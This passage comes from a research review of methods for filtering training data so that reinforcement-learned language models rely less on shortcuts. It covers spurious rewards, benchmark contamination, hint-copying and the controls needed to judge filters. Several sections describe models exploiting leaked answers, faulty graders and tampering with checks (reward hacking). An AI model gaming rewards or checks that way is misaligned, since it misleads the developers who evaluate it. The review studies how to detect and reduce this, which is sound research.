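Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence on its own that reasoning improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, giving each response a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on the correct answer. Rewarding the model for particular wrong answers raised accuracy by about 24 points.

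A developer who tested a new filter only on this model could therefore see a 20-point gain even if neither the filter nor the reward carried any information. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong-answer rewards mostly had no effect or reduced accuracy.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the rewards brought out habits the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it wrote without running. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training, about 90% or more of its answers included code. This shift can't explain the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is little more than half of the gain from random rewards.

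Random rewards can strengthen a habit through what Shao and colleagues call clipping bias. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability. It stops pushing the probability further once the ratio of new to old leaves a certain band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out inside the band, but only downward pushes remain above it and only upward ones below it. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the band on either side, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below the band but can't rise above it, because the upper edge would be 1.02, so on balance the pushes raise its probability further.

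### Contamination as the explanation

The habit could also be reciting answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
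| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. When given as much as 80% of each problem, the same model completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems, probably because the end of a problem is often easy to guess. A developer who runs this test should therefore include some problems that the model can't have seen.

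The random-reward gains fit this pattern fairly well. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded with the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This supports the contamination explanation, but long decimal arithmetic is also a different task from MATH-500, and the reward depended on how close the answer was instead of being 0 or 1. Random rewards might have failed because a habit that helps with competition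 problems doesn't help with arithmetic.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As training with wrong-answer rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became easier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to predict, but the full text, including the problems, became harder. For Llama and OLMo, both became harder. They also traced the recall to particular layers and report that they could strengthen or suppress it by scaling certain neurons there. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which also counts questions the model really learned to solve. In their partial-problem test, Qwen3-8B had the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had none.

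Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and conclude that contamination can't be the only cause. They also calculate that clipping bias is too weak to teach the model anything directly and mainly makes its output less varied. The QwQ result is weak evidence against contamination because QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen. The experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500. The Llama result is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with Shao's and Wu's results. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to the way researchers ran the evaluations.

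Contamination is therefore a well-supported explanation for much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on older benchmarks, but this has not been established for every model. This matters for sample selection because many of the mathematics experiments use Qwen2.5 models. Comparing two filters on the same model partly controls for contamination, since both runs start from a model that has memorized the same problems. But a filter could still score higher because it happens to keep more of those problems.

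### Testing with the cue, without it and with it reversed

If the developer knows the cue, she should measure accuracy with the cue present, absent and pointing to a wrong answer. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Right hint | No hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| After filter A | 40% | 35% | 33% |
| After filter B | 60% | 45% | 30% |

Filter A reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong hints from 40 points to 7, so the model has almost stopped copying, but its accuracy without a hint did not improve. Filter B left a gap of 30 points, so the model still copies a lot, but its accuracy without a hint rose by 10 points. If a developer reported only one of these measures, their choice of measure would determine which filter they preferred.

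### Comparing full and partial input

For tasks with an image or a video, she can compare accuracy with and without it. A simple ratio of the two is misleading, because guessing raises both. Ye, Jiang and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy expected from chance:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On two image benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, the raw ratios for a 3-billion-parameter model were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction they fell to 0.27 and 0.66, so the model relied on the images far more on BLINK.

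The comparison should also include data from outside the training distribution. In Shin and colleagues' video experiment, the gap between accuracy with the video and accuracy from text alone widened from 29.8 to 39.8 points during fine-tuning. That result alone would suggest that the model had learned to use the video more. On the Perception Test, which was outside the training distribution, the gap shrank from 39.8 to 22.8 points, although part of this drop comes from how the researchers filtered the test questions.

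### Changing the problem, the shortcut and the source

Developers can use altered problems to test whether a model is relying on remembered answers. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and the answer is 7. Given only the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem and answered 7. Rewording the question tests whether the model depends on the familiar phrasing, but a model that remembers the answer could still pass because 7 remains correct. Changing the numbers is a stricter test if it also changes the answer. Replacing 2²⁴ with 2³⁶ changes the answer to 8, but replacing it with 2³⁰ leaves it at 7. New numbers can also make a problem harder, so the developer should give the same altered problems to a model trained without the filter for comparison.

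Researchers should also test for a shortcut that the filter never targeted. They could leak the answer in some training problems and use a faulty grader for others, then choose the filter's cutoff using only the leaks. If filtering also makes the model exploit the grader less, the filter detects something more general than leaks. If the model exploits the grader more, it has only switched shortcuts. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested gradient fingerprints on leaks and on guessing, but in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether a filter tuned on one shortcut also reduces another.

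Testing on tasks from another source guards against gains that come only from patterns shared by the training and test data. The plot-reading model of Ye, Jiang and colleagues also improved on coordinate tasks the researchers built independently of its training set, and on two kinds of question it had never trained on.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, generated problems about probabilities in networks of ten yes-or-no variables. The problems were of three kinds: what to expect after observing a variable, what to expect after setting it to a value, and what would have happened if a variable had been different. They trained models on one kind at a time and tested them on all three. They also removed test questions in which the observation or change made no measurable difference to the answer, since a model could ignore it and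 still be right. Other developers could do the same to remove this shortcut from an existing test set.

### Judging the steps separately

A correct answer to a new problem doesn't show that the steps behind it are valid. Lu, Zhao and colleagues used o4-mini to look for errors in 80 responses to each kind of question, before and after reinforcement learning. In models that were competent enough at the start, errors such as confusing an observed variable with one that someone had set became less common. The 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, tried to work through the probabilities before training, usually without success, and gave the answer directly afterwards.

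The judge should have no part in the filter and should assess enough responses to limit sampling error. If half of 80 responses contain an error, the standard error of that rate is about 5.6 percentage points. The experiment used no filter, so better steps after filtered training may come from ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer needs suitable controls to tell whether the filter contributed.

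### What the controls rule out

The most useful control is a model trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. It shows how much of the gain comes from further training on less data, regardless of which samples remain. Wang, Pham and colleagues include a random subset, though their main text doesn't give its size. If the filter removes mostly hard or short problems, the developer should also draw a random subset that matches the filtered set's mix of difficulty and length. Otherwise, any advantage over the random subset may come from the change in that mix.

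Both models should also train for the same number of steps. With batches of 64, three passes through 10,000 samples take 469 steps, while three passes through the 6,900 left after filtering take 323. The filtered model may use the shortcut less simply because it trained less. Steps and passes can't both be equal when the datasets differ in size, so if the filtered set is much smaller than the full one, the random subset is the better comparison.

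Stopping both runs at the same reward is a poor substitute. In the plot-reading experiment, the reward exceeded 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy at finding points in denser plots kept rising until step 75.

Repeating each run with different random seeds shows whether a difference between methods could be luck. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a 3-point difference is only 1.4 times its standard error with one run per method, but 2.4 times with three runs each. On Perception Test, VETO led ordinary SFT by 3.2 points, and Shin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.7 for each, so the difference is probably real. On MVBench, the lead was 1.5 points with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8, which is much less certain.

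If the filter uses clean examples, the baseline should train on them too. Otherwise, any improvement over the baseline could come from the clean data rather than the filter. The ShortcutScore experiment lacked this control.

The starting model should also be tested fairly. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, so much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

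### How the main selection studies compare

The last column is about whether the researchers measured the result with something the filter did not use.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Shortcut | Main controls | Independent outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | 3 and 4 billion | Planted leaks, natural guessing | Random subset, clean prompts | Yes, but lucky guesses count as correct |
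| Khalifa and colleagues | 7 billion | Natural tampering | Same data with the hacks left in | No, but the check is exact |
| Cao and colleagues | 3.2 million | Planted | Eleven other methods | Partly, since test results guided the settings |
| Shin and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Natural | Untrained model, several seeds | No, the same kind of text-only test |
| Dong and colleagues | 7 billion | Natural | Random subset of equal size | Yes, but not a test of image use |
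| Li, Xu and colleagues | 7 billion | Natural | Each step of the method separately | Partly, since one test resembles the filter |
| Liu, Miao and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Natural | Usual loss, other update schedules | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Natural | Ordinary training, several penalties | Yes for accuracy, no for flawed reasoning |
| Ye, Yu and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | Natural | Ordinary training, equal compute | Yes, a different judge |
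| *SimHack* | 0.6 and 4 billion | Planted | Simpler orders, repeated runs | No, the same hacking labels |

None of these studies combines a natural shortcut, a random subset of equal size and an independent test of whether the model still uses the shortcut.

### Better reasoning or less use of one cue?

The fingerprint results for mathematics and programming are good evidence that filtering can make a model depend less on a leak. They are weaker evidence of better reasoning, because a model that could already solve a problem but copied the hint instead will do better on the counterfactual test once it ignores the hint. Wang, Pham and colleagues report accuracy with right hints and on the counterfactual test, but their main results don't include the filtered model's accuracy without any hint, which would help show whether its reasoning improved.

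*Countdown-Code* provides stronger evidence that filtering preserved a skill, because its true reward counts only correct solutions to the original puzzle. But the same model also improved through reinforcement learning without any SFT. The experiment therefore shows that filtering prevented damage from the SFT data, but not that it produced better reasoning than skipping SFT.

FAPO, which gives flawed solutions a lower reward, had about the same lead over ordinary training on the newer AIME 2025 problems as on those from 2024, so its lead probably doesn't come from memorised answers. The evidence that its solutions also contain fewer flaws is weaker, because it comes mostly from a judge that also helped train the flaw detector. Ye, Yu and colleagues tested their rollout filter with a separate judge but found only a small drop in flawed answers.

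The best evidence that a model learned a new skill comes from the plot-reading experiment by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, where training without the images produced almost none of the gain. But they built new tasks that had no shortcut, and nobody has shown that filtering an existing dataset produces a similar gain.
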